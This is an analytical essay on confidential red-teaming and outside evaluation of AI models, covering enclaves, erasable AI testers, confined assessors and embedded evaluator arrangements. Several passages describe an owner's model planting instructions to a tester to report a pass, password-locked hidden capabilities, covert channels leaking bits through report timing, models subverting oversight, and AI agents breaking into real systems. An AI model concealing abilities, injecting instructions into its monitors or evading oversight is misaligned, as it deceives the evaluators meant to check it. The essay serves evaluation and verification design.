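The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with published weights, on Amazon enclaves that had no GPU. It produced about two tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The paper's headline claim is that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but its price list puts 100,000 tokens at $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches a run on ordinary processors without an enclave. Enclaves with GPUs have since removed most of the extra cost.

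In the prototype, the model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but 57.4% excluding answers that the marking program could not read. An evaluator who received only the lower score would have mistaken a formatting problem for a lack of knowledge. A better program would report the unreadable answers separately, but whoever writes it has to anticipate the problem before the run.

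An owner who cannot tell what the result of a secret test encodes can rely on the regulator, which has read the code. This works only where both sides trust the same regulator, which is plausible for two companies in one country but much less plausible for two rival states. Schnabl and colleagues also consider distrust of the hardware maker. The parties could repeat the test on several makers' enclaves, and each could believe the result from the enclave whose maker it trusts. But a flaw in any one of those enclaves could then expose both the weights and the questions.

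Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank, wants approved programs to look inside the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, had argued that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclaves for Pour Demain's trial, list four operations that the design would permit:

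- copying out the model's internal signals, known as activations, as it processes a prompt
- changing those signals to see how the model's behaviour changes
- recording which of the model's specialised parts handle a given prompt
- measuring how strongly each part of a prompt affects the answer

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a very similar design. A standard interface would give test programs these signals but not the weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much data could leave. The tests are meant to find faults that conversation cannot reliably detect, such as an ability that the model conceals or dangerous knowledge that its developer only partly removed. According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

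Pour Demain tried an existing tool for reading activations, made by the UK's AI Security Institute, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. With the tool attached, confidential computing slowed the model by 33%, compared with the usual 5% to 7%. Normally a GPU replays a recorded list of instructions for each token. The tool cannot work during a replay, so the main processor has to send every instruction separately over the encrypted link. In runs on another model, a task that took 0.49 seconds in a normal enclave took 2.17 seconds with the tool. Most of that increase came from not replaying recorded instructions and would have occurred without encryption. An evaluator could tolerate this slowdown for a few thousand prompts.

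The harder objection is that activations leaving the enclave can reveal a model's design. For example, the number of values from one layer shows that layer's width. The exit controls could release only summaries, but researchers often have to study unfamiliar signals for some time before they know which summary to ask for. The trial did not test this conflict, because the weights of GLM-5.1 are public and there was no design to protect. A standard interface would at least shorten review, since an owner could approve each operation once and allow it in many tests.

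### An AI tester that can be erased

An AI tester might follow up on answers as a person does, without keeping any memory of the session afterwards. The evaluator would load a second model into the enclave next to the owner's. This model would choose each prompt based on the owner's model's earlier answers and report a result of an agreed size. No one would have to approve the individual prompts. When the enclave shut down, that copy of the tester would be erased along with everything it had seen, and the evaluator would still have the original.

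Published proposals come close to approved tests with no person in the session. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, suggest that a capable model could act as the trusted third party between people who distrust each other. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, and the inputs and outputs they will allow. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores personal data insecurely, but the business does not want the regulator to read its code. A model reads the code and the database and can answer only "YES" or "NO".

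The scheme works only if the model retains nothing between uses, information flows only along agreed paths, and the model is competent and trustworthy. Shumailov and colleagues say that all three conditions were only partly achievable when they wrote. In another of their examples, which is directly relevant to the Gemini pilot, a public model could read an owner's private code inside the enclave and check it against the evaluator's concerns. They call this a soft guarantee because the model could miss something, but AVERI had no guarantee for the code it could not inspect.

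The post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* comes with a working demonstration of the general idea. Both parties sign a plan that lists every instruction to the model, every piece of code and every output, and the demonstration runs the plan in a real enclave. It is not yet secure. Anyone can sign in as either party, and no opponent has seriously tried to break it.

In both proposals the model answers agreed questions about private data. Red-teaming would be harder, because everything the tester reads comes from the model under test. The owner could train its model to hide instructions to the tester in its answers, such as an order to report a pass. This is a form of prompt injection. If the tester is a publicly available model, the owner can practise on its own copy until the injection works.

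The post offers two defences. The plan could name several suitable models and choose one at random when the test starts, so that an injection would have to work on all of them. Each side could also place its own secret filter in front of the tester. Another option is a model the evaluator has never published. The owner could not practise on it, but could not inspect it either. A one-bit result would still protect the weights, but the owner would have to accept a verdict from a model it knew nothing about.

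A tester may also raise a false alarm. Under the appeals procedure in the post, the accused party submits evidence to clear itself, and the enclave checks that evidence under rules both sides have signed. For instance, a company might show that an apparent reference to a public figure is the internal name of a product. An owner whose model supposedly gave dangerous advice would have more trouble because it would need to know what the tester asked, and the enclave may have erased the conversation. The parties could keep an encrypted copy that only the enclave can open, but they would lose some of the benefit of erasure.

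Shumailov and colleagues noted in early 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs did not protect the contents of their own memory as CPUs do, or guarantee that those contents were erased after use. To ensure erasure, operators would have to isolate the machine and turn the power off and on again. An inspector would want to see this done rather than rely on the host's assurance.

Erasing the tester also erases the information it gathered about attacking the model. The evaluator might learn that the safeguards had failed but not how, and the owner would not know what to repair. A slightly longer result would help. If the tester tried 50 known types of attack, it could report success or failure for each in 50 bits, and the owner would know which types the safeguards had failed to stop.

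The AI tester's competence was an obvious weakness in 2025. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether any two connected points in a coloured network shared a colour, and it was right only 35% of the time. Far stronger models have replaced it. But neither proposal measures how an AI tester compares with a human red-teamer, and a model that reliably answers agreed questions may still miss something nobody thought to ask about.

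The post on the boxed auditor leaves that job to people. It cites METR, which has already placed a red-teamer inside Anthropic, and suggests that such a person look around the company for questions worth asking. She would turn each question into an approved program that might send out a single bit a week. She would return from time to time to check that the programs were still connected to the company's real systems and to look for new questions.

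## The case for confined assessors who report only a verdict

Supporters of confined assessors accept that a person will remember what she sees, so they would let her examine a rival's model inside a sealed building and limit what she can tell anyone outside. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes such a scheme for rival states, one of which has to show the other that it is keeping to an agreement on AI. In the report, an assessor judges compliance from information she has permission to see, while an inspector visits data centres to check the buildings and machines.

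### What people would add to automated tests

Harack and colleagues describe a range of arrangements. At one end, only software examines the owner's material, much as in the approved tests. At the other, human assessors explore it freely, with the help of all the automated tools. Closer to the human end, the evaluator can trust the outcome somewhat more, but the owner has more reason to fear that an assessor will remember secrets or smuggle them out.

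They suggest four uses for people:

- as a stop-gap while developers are still building the automated tests
- as a final source of overall judgement, beyond the narrow checks that software can make
- as a red team for the assessment results, drawing on knowledge of the context
- as an escalation step, when an automated test finds something wrong or the evaluator challenges a particular item

An assessor who red-teams the results rather than the model would look for reasons the automated tests might have reached the wrong answer, and she might never send the model a prompt.

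Software carries out most of the assessment in this scheme. In his 2026 article, Harack explains that all parties can inspect code down to the byte and prove that it does only its job, but nobody can offer that guarantee for a human inspector. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 working draft on checking compliance with AI agreements between rival states, recommends eliminating manual inspection wherever possible, both to protect secrets and because millions of computing jobs a day would need screening. AI agents would make many of the judgements instead.

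If automated tests keep improving, people will be needed less as a stop-gap. They will probably be needed for longer to handle escalations, because two states that disagree about what the software found can hardly settle the disagreement by running it again.

### A data centre that neither side controls

The assessor would work in what Harack and colleagues call a neutral mutually verified data centre. A third country or an international institution would run it, and both sides would check its hardware, staff and physical security. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. In case of an attack, each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building without asking the other.

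Under this arrangement, neither the owner, who might read the tests, nor the evaluator, who might steal the weights, has to host the enclave. The host country could still seize the building, which is one reason for the right to wipe the machines. Harack and colleagues don't expect hosting to give a country much power otherwise, especially if there are centres in several countries and no country can threaten to cut off the service.

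The owner also has to show that it has brought the right material. Monitoring equipment in the owner's data centre would produce cryptographic commitments while the owner trains or runs a model there. These are short strings that tie the owner to specific data without revealing it. Software in the neutral centre would later check the data the owner brings against those strings. An owner that brought a tamer model than the one it really uses would fail this check, provided the monitoring covered every machine running the real one.

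For the most sensitive work, the centre could have no outside connection. Couriers would bring in encrypted data and deliver the decryption keys separately. But cutting the connections would also block the information both sides need from inside the building to know that nobody is tampering with the building. Harack and colleagues leave this problem open, but note that a wired centre could instead allow a few agreed kinds of outgoing message and control them tightly.

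They think construction of neutral data centres could plausibly start at once, but that the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They know of no civilian AI data centre that experts believe could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. If neutral centres prove infeasible, several of their proposals fail, including this one.

### One bit per judgement

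Automated tests would examine the owner's material in the neutral centre, and the assessor could then view particular parts of the data or summary measurements of it. The owner would have to approve each grant of access through a voting system that itself runs in an enclave. Controlled viewing has commercial precedents, since Microsoft and Huawei let governments read their source code in closely guarded rooms.

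After each judgement, the assessor would send both sides one bit, meaning "compliant" or "not compliant". Harack and colleagues compare this to a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs still require too much computing to use at scale, so the scheme would rely on a trusted person instead.

Each verdict, like the pass or fail result of an approved test, carries at most one bit. Two hundred verdicts carry at most 200 bits, or 25 bytes, enough for four or five words of plain text. The padded three-hour chat described earlier could release more than 100,000 times as much.

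The 25-byte limit holds only if nothing about the reports can vary except the verdicts. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) studied how a state might sneak information out of a monitored data centre, and found that the timing and order of messages can carry a good deal. The same applies to an assessor. If she can report at any minute of an eight-hour day, she has 480 moments to choose from, and her choice can add up to log₂ 480, or about 8.9 bits, to her one-bit verdict. If she can also deliver 200 verdicts in any order, the order alone could carry about 1,245 bits, six times as much as the verdicts.

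Cankaya and colleagues propose sending data out on a fixed schedule and in a fixed order. The neutral centre could release all verdicts at a set time, for example noon on Friday, in the order of the agreed questions. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes equipment that could do this. A device belonging to the owner would receive each report and send it on at a set time, and passive optical splitters would give both sides a copy of the signal so each could check that the other had not altered it. Harack and colleagues leave the method open and mention a low-tech alternative, a flag that observers can see from far outside the building.

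Missing reports can carry information too. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a data centre could send about 13 bits by breaking off an 8,000-token answer at a chosen point and blaming a hardware fault. An assessor could similarly claim to be ill or say her terminal is broken at a chosen moment. The parties could agree on how many such faults to tolerate before they become suspicious. Cankaya and colleagues consider it "likely futile" to try to stop every bit.

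A dishonest assessor could hardly use all 200 bits to send a message, because her verdicts would then not depend on the model. Suppose the model passes every question and she can report five false failures without being caught. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose those five, so her choice carries about 31 bits, enough to send a nine-digit number to an accomplice who knows the code.

Several honest verdicts can also reveal confidential information when combined, so the owner has to examine each question, as it would for an approved test. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether the owner's code uses a certain algorithm. One such test reveals a little about how the owner builds its models, and a series might reveal a lot.

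### The nuclear precedent

Arms control researchers have worked for decades on a similar way to inspect nuclear warheads. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the measurements would reveal its design. Researchers therefore put the instruments behind an information barrier, which hides the measurements and shows only whether they meet an agreed threshold. MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* describes a system from the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos that checks whether an object contains plutonium, whether its isotopic ratio is below one threshold and whether its mass is above another. The system shows a green light if the result matches the declaration and a red light if it doesn't.

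The precedent of nuclear warhead verification supports the one-bit report better than it supports the human assessor, because no inspector sees the secret measurements. That makes it closer to an approved test. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, nuclear researchers have also spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, present a proof of concept that avoids digital processing altogether. It uses a circuit of separate analogue parts that counts neutrons only in chosen energy ranges.

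The choice of questions can itself be secret. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that the properties an inspector checks must describe real warheads, so a list of them may be sensitive. An evaluator with a list of questions about biological weapons would have the same problem.

### Restrictions after the work

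The 25-byte limit applies only while the assessor is inside, and she will still remember what she saw after she leaves. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest placing restrictions on her afterwards that depend on what she has seen.

A moderate restriction would ban the red-teamer from working for any state or major AI company for a set number of years. That would rule out many of the employers who want her skills, so the job would need to pay well or carry some other reward. At the extreme, she would live and work for years in isolated places that the owner had checked.

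Harack and colleagues think the extreme version would be unworkable in most cases. They would reserve it for a dispute that no automated test can settle and that might otherwise destroy an important agreement. An assessor and her government might then decide that her isolation was justified. To make the arrangement less wasteful, they suggest that she could see the most sensitive material early in her term, then move on to lower-stakes assessments while the restrictions were still in force.

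### From documents to conversation

In Harack and colleagues' scheme, assessors inspect either parts of digital objects, such as training plans, models and records of how a state has used them, or measurements of those objects. Harack and colleagues do not describe assessors conversing live with a model, so using the scheme for red-teaming extends it.

Some of their doubts about human assessors apply less to a conversation with a model. They question whether a person could find anything in a very large object that her tools had not already shown her, since training datasets and finished models run from gigabytes to petabytes. They expect people to do better with small objects, such as a plan for how a state will use a model. A three-hour conversation is also small, and the tester reads every answer.

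Confinement would also make it unnecessary to filter those answers for trade secrets, because she could not send them anywhere. She could follow up every hint, as the tester of the television chatbot did, without asking anyone to approve her next prompt.

Consent is harder to adapt. The owner of a document knows what it is agreeing to show, but a model's answer does not exist until the tester asks her question. If the owner voted on every answer, it could stop the tester whenever she came close to a fault, which is also the problem with approving each follow-up prompt. The owner would have to consent to the whole session in advance, including its subjects, length and model version. It would give up control over individual answers and rely on the building and the later restrictions to keep them secret.

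Free conversation can still miss a dangerous ability. An owner might train a model to hide the ability unless the prompt contains a secret password, and a tester without the password could talk to the model for months without seeing it. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether even skilled people with full access to the model and its training data would catch this. Such people might need to train new models with the owner's algorithm on other data, to see how capable the algorithm's models ought to be.

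### What a one-bit verdict leaves out

A failed test is much better evidence than a passed one. One clear example is enough to show that a model breaks a rule, but a pass means only that the assessor found no example in the time she had. A one-bit report doesn't show how long she searched.

A bare verdict also has the same drawback as an AI tester that is erased afterwards, because the owner doesn't learn what to repair. If a confined assessor had tested the television chatbot and reported only a failure, the broadcaster would know that its assistant could reveal who dies, but not that the tester had worked it out by comparing two lists of characters. The broadcaster might then train the assistant to refuse direct questions more firmly, which would leave the fault in place. This drawback is serious for a company that invited red-teamers in order to fix its product, though it matters little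 to a state that only wants to know whether its rival is complying.

Outsiders cannot check an assessor's judgement. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that when an automated check fails, the result does not show whether somebody cheated, a memory chip malfunctioned or the software wrongly flagged an unusual case. An assessor's "not compliant" would be just as ambiguous. The draft recommends that the parties agree beforehand on a series of steps that each disclose a little more and end with a finding of either error or bad faith.

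The parties could also test the assessors. In the system that MacArthur describes, inspectors can measure unclassified material with all the data displayed, which gives them confidence that the equipment works before they rely on its lights. Assessors could similarly practise on public models with planted faults, and the neutral centre could publish how many of the faults they found.

A second assessor would help if her mistakes were independent of the first one's. Harack and colleagues calculate that if a cheat has a 20% chance of beating one verification method and a 5% chance of beating a separate one, the chance of beating both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. Two red-teamers who learned the same techniques would probably miss some of the same faults, so the gain would be smaller.

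### How much more could she report?

The parties could allow a longer report that is still very short. It could grade failures by severity, or it could be a fixed form on which the assessor picks the kind of failure from a list of eight, grades its severity from one to five, places the number of prompts it took in one of four bands, and marks whether the attack worked a second time. This form allows 8 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 320 descriptions of a failure, or 321 possible reports including a pass.

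| Report on each judgement | Possible values | Most it can carry | Total for 200 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit | 25 bytes |
| Pass, fail or unable to tell | 3 | 1.6 bits | 40 bytes |
| Pass, or one of four grades of failure | 5 | 2.3 bits | 58 bytes |
| Fixed form | 321 | 8.3 bits | 208 bytes |
| Free text of 600 characters | Too many to list | 4,800 bits | 120,000 bytes |

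These totals assume a fixed schedule and order. The broadcaster would learn from the form that its assistant reliably reveals plot details after about three prompts, and 200 judgements would fit within 208 bytes. A short paragraph of free text would be far more useful for repairs, but it could carry almost 600 times as much as the form, and nobody could easily tell whether its wording contained a hidden message.

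The owner and the evaluator can receive different reports. The limit on length protects the owner's secrets, which the owner already knows, so an assessor could send the evaluator one bit and the owner a full description of the fault, encrypted for the owner alone. That description would reveal one of the evaluator's methods, which the evaluator might accept for a serious fault but not for a minor one.

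*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* suggests disclosing less in disputes by outputting only a hash of the data that broke the rules. This works for records the owner already holds, because the owner can look up the one that matches the hash. It would not help after a secret conversation, since the owner would have no copy of the exchange to compare.

### The right to refuse a test

The scheme needs the owner's consent, so the owner can always refuse. Harack and colleagues assume the same right for automated tests, which an owner could reject after reading the code. An honest owner may have good reasons to refuse, for instance if a test of a military model would expose a weakness in its country's defences. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) class inspections of AI developers among the methods that need the suspected country's approval in *Verification methods for international AI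 agreements*. They expect a country's willingness to approve inspections to depend partly on how much it distrusts the others and which AI risks worry it most.

The owner cannot judge a test without reading it, but if the evaluator reveals the test, the owner can prepare for it. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to exchange alternative proposals, and do not know how this would end. An assessor could help here too, by reading the hidden test inside the centre and reporting whether it does what the evaluator declared. The owner could send its own assessor or accept one from a neutral country.

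If an owner refuses a reasonable test, other states may take that as a sign that it is breaking the agreement. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make this presumption official, as in nuclear non-proliferation. It could also define refusal as a breach of procedure, so nobody would have to prove what the owner was hiding.

A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation when honest owners rarely refuse. Suppose ten of 100 owners are breaking the agreement, and eight of those ten refuse a certain test. If 20% of the 90 honest owners also refuse, only eight of the 26 refusals, or 31%, come from violators. If the evaluator narrows the test so that it touches fewer secrets, and only 2% of honest owners refuse while the eight violators still do, about 82% of the refusals come from violators. An evaluator who wants refusals to count as evidence should therefore write tests that an honest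 owner can easily accept.

Refusals can themselves reveal information, because an owner who accepts questions on nine subjects and refuses the tenth shows the evaluator where to look. One solution is to let each owner refuse a fixed number of subjects without giving reasons. Harack and colleagues propose something similar for the early stages of an agreement, when each state could exempt a limited number of sites or computing jobs from scrutiny. In a red-teaming agreement, an owner might be allowed to refuse up to five of 50 subjects, and a sixth refusal would count as a breach. A guilty owner would refuse the five subjects where it had most to hide, so evaluators could detect only violations that showed up in more than five subjects.

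## The case for broad access by trusted outside evaluators

Supporters of broad access accept that testers will learn and remember some of the model owner's secrets. They think the owner is safe enough if it screens the testers, signs a contract with their employer and logs what they do. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers, security testers and consumer product laboratories.

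They call their proposal frontier AI auditing. Outside experts would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with the relevant standards. The auditors could examine the model's internals, its training and the company's governance records, interview staff, and change the scope of the audit as problems emerged. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, which carry out such evaluations. These organisations have an interest in wider access, but they also have the most experience of working without it.

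### What wider access can uncover

A tester who can only exchange messages with the public version of a model may miss a dangerous ability that its safeguards hide. Charnock and colleagues add that rate limits can leave evaluators with too few answers for a statistically sound result. Evaluators who can read the model's written reasoning can better tell whether it is refusing a task or unable to do it. If they also know how the developer ran its own tests, they can look for what those tests left out. Wider access and more time also reduce false alarms, because evaluators can rerun a test that gave a worrying result and check it for mistakes.

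In the television example, a tester who could read the assistant's instructions might have seen at once that they forbade only direct answers about deaths. She would then have had a reason to compare lists of characters before the assistant revealed anything.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that risk depends on the software around the model, the hardware and the way the company makes decisions, as well as on the model itself. Evaluators who test only one component can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the whole system. For example, a model might behave well throughout a test while the company's staff ignore alarms from their own monitoring system. This is a serious objection to relying on enclaves, because testing a model inside one doesn't show how the company operates.

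Some evidence suggests that people with inside access find vulnerabilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reports that one of its staff spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and keeping them secure. The red-teamer found several new vulnerabilities. A conversation with a model in an enclave would not have reached those systems. But one exercise cannot show how many of these vulnerabilities a tester with narrower access would have found.

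### Levels of access and the European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, requires its signatories to give outside evaluators appropriate access to a model, information about it and time to test it, along with adequate resources. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the code does not explain what each of these involves. They propose three levels of access to fill the gap:

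- At the first level, which they equate with best practice, evaluators get black-box access and minimal information. This might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- At the second, the state of the art, evaluators get grey-box access and substantial information. This might suit a model with markedly greater abilities than its predecessor.
- At the third, the innovative level, evaluators get white-box access and comprehensive information. This might suit a step change in ability, or a release that depends on the evaluators' results.

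These equivalences are the researchers' own interpretation of the code, and they expect the standards to change. A tester who chats with a model in an enclave would be at the first level unless the owner also gave her documents or let her see the model's internals.

The time evaluators get varies as much as their access does. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest evaluations that Charnock and colleagues consider last more than 20 working days. With that much time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and fix the ones that go wrong.

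Brundage and colleagues use a separate scale of four assurance levels to describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The first level is the best of current practice. The second gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on what the company says about itself, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

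### METR's team inside Anthropic

In late 2026, developers moved towards giving trusted outside evaluators broad access. They had already let outside teams test models with their own methods. OpenAI, for example, gave evaluators secure access to early versions of GPT-5. In the newer arrangements, evaluators work inside the company.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question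 these redactions without revealing what they cover.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants these evaluators to be experts who hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

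Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio started in the first tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators who red-team a model's knowledge of weapons may therefore have fewer rights to publish than those who review how the company works.

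### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the agreements the company signed with four organisations in November 2026. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly pursue goals of their own; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

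| Arrangement | Scope | Right to publish | Owner's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Without approval | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice. Six people for four months. | Two reports | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
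| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent publication | Redaction and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests. Six weeks. | One report, on released models only | Advance sight of the report and redaction of non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Will publish, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Redaction and requests for delay |

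In METR's row, "reinforcement learning" means training that rewards a model for successful results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives the scope of METR's and Goodfire's work.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If all six of Apollo's people worked full time, they would have about 4,000 hours for these questions, the equivalent of more than 1,300 three-hour sessions. An outsider could attempt the second question in a chat session, but the other three require records that only the company has.

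*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a rule that Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce's terms are stricter. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about it. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for further access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

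Critics noticed the difference because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

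Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's work is narrower than METR had proposed. It also describes an earlier investigation by three outside researchers, two of them from METR, into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The researchers had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Wide access is of limited use to a small team that doesn't have time to read what it receives.

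### Redacted evidence

An owner can withhold a great deal of information without changing the evaluator's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

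METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

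McCandlish also said this work began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The redactions are therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic will use its narrower powers under the October terms.

METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that depended entirely on Anthropic's goodwill might not have published that disagreement.

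The amount an owner redacts probably depends on the subject. In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR says no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The later study of research speed came much closer to the know-how that competitors want. A red-teaming report might fall in between, because a list of successful attacks reveals little about how to train a model but a good deal about its safeguards.

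Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders should settle for an evaluator's judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard for verifying a company's claims. She argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Her objection applies even more strongly to a confined assessor's one-bit verdict, which comes with no evidence.

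### Which controls would carry over to an enclave

For the RUSI report, a project supported by Google, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts on how to keep outside access secure. They identify seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that persists after it should have ended. In a matrix, they give each risk an indicative severity under six types of access, which range from sending prompts to using the owner's computing infrastructure.

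Hurel and colleagues match these risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. The controls follow familiar security principles. Evaluators get only the access the test requires, keep it only as long as they need it, and store as little data as possible. Everyone plans as if an attacker will get in somewhere. Charnock and colleagues list practical versions from other industries, including temporary accounts that disable themselves, logs of who connected and what they did, personnel screening, escorts and on-site reading rooms.

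| Control | With ordinary access | In an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Access limited to the evaluation | The owner's server offers only the agreed functions. | Carries over. The loader contains the list, and both sides can check it. |
| A fixed red-teaming window | The owner closes the account. | Carries over. The loader stops, or the key server refuses to release the weights. |
| Login details that expire | The owner cancels them. | Carries over. The loader can reject an expired login. |
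| Session logging | The owner keeps the log and can read the prompts. | Carries over in a different form. The loader can encrypt the log so that neither side can open it alone. |
| Personnel screening | The owner or evaluator vets the testers. | Unchanged. Hardware cannot tell whether a person is honest. |
| Rules on stored transcripts | The contract says what the evaluator must delete. | Carries over only in part. The loader controls its own copy, but not one on the tester's terminal. |

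Expiring logins are worth the trouble because attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of paid credit. Among other intrusion attempts in May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. If someone stole a red-teamer's login for a secret model, a three-hour expiry would limit the damage to one session.

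Contracts and screening do little about honest mistakes. OpenAI describes a cybersecurity test by the outside evaluator Irregular in which the models were supposed to attack a simulated target without internet access. A configuration error gave the models internet access, and the fictional target had the same name as a real website. One model broke into the real site. An enclave could have prevented this if both sides had approved software with no route to the internet and checked the attestation before starting. But if the approved software had contained the same mistake, it would have passed the check.

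A full log of a session deters the tester from stealing secrets, but it also reveals the tester's methods to the model's owner. Advocates of broad access tend to settle this conflict in the owner's favour. An encrypted log would let the parties open only the disputed part of a session. They would still need to agree beforehand on who may request this, as part of deciding who controls the transcripts.

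### When competitors tested each other

The closest precedent for commercial rivals probing each other's models came in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both published their results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company used the other's online interface, with some external safeguards relaxed.

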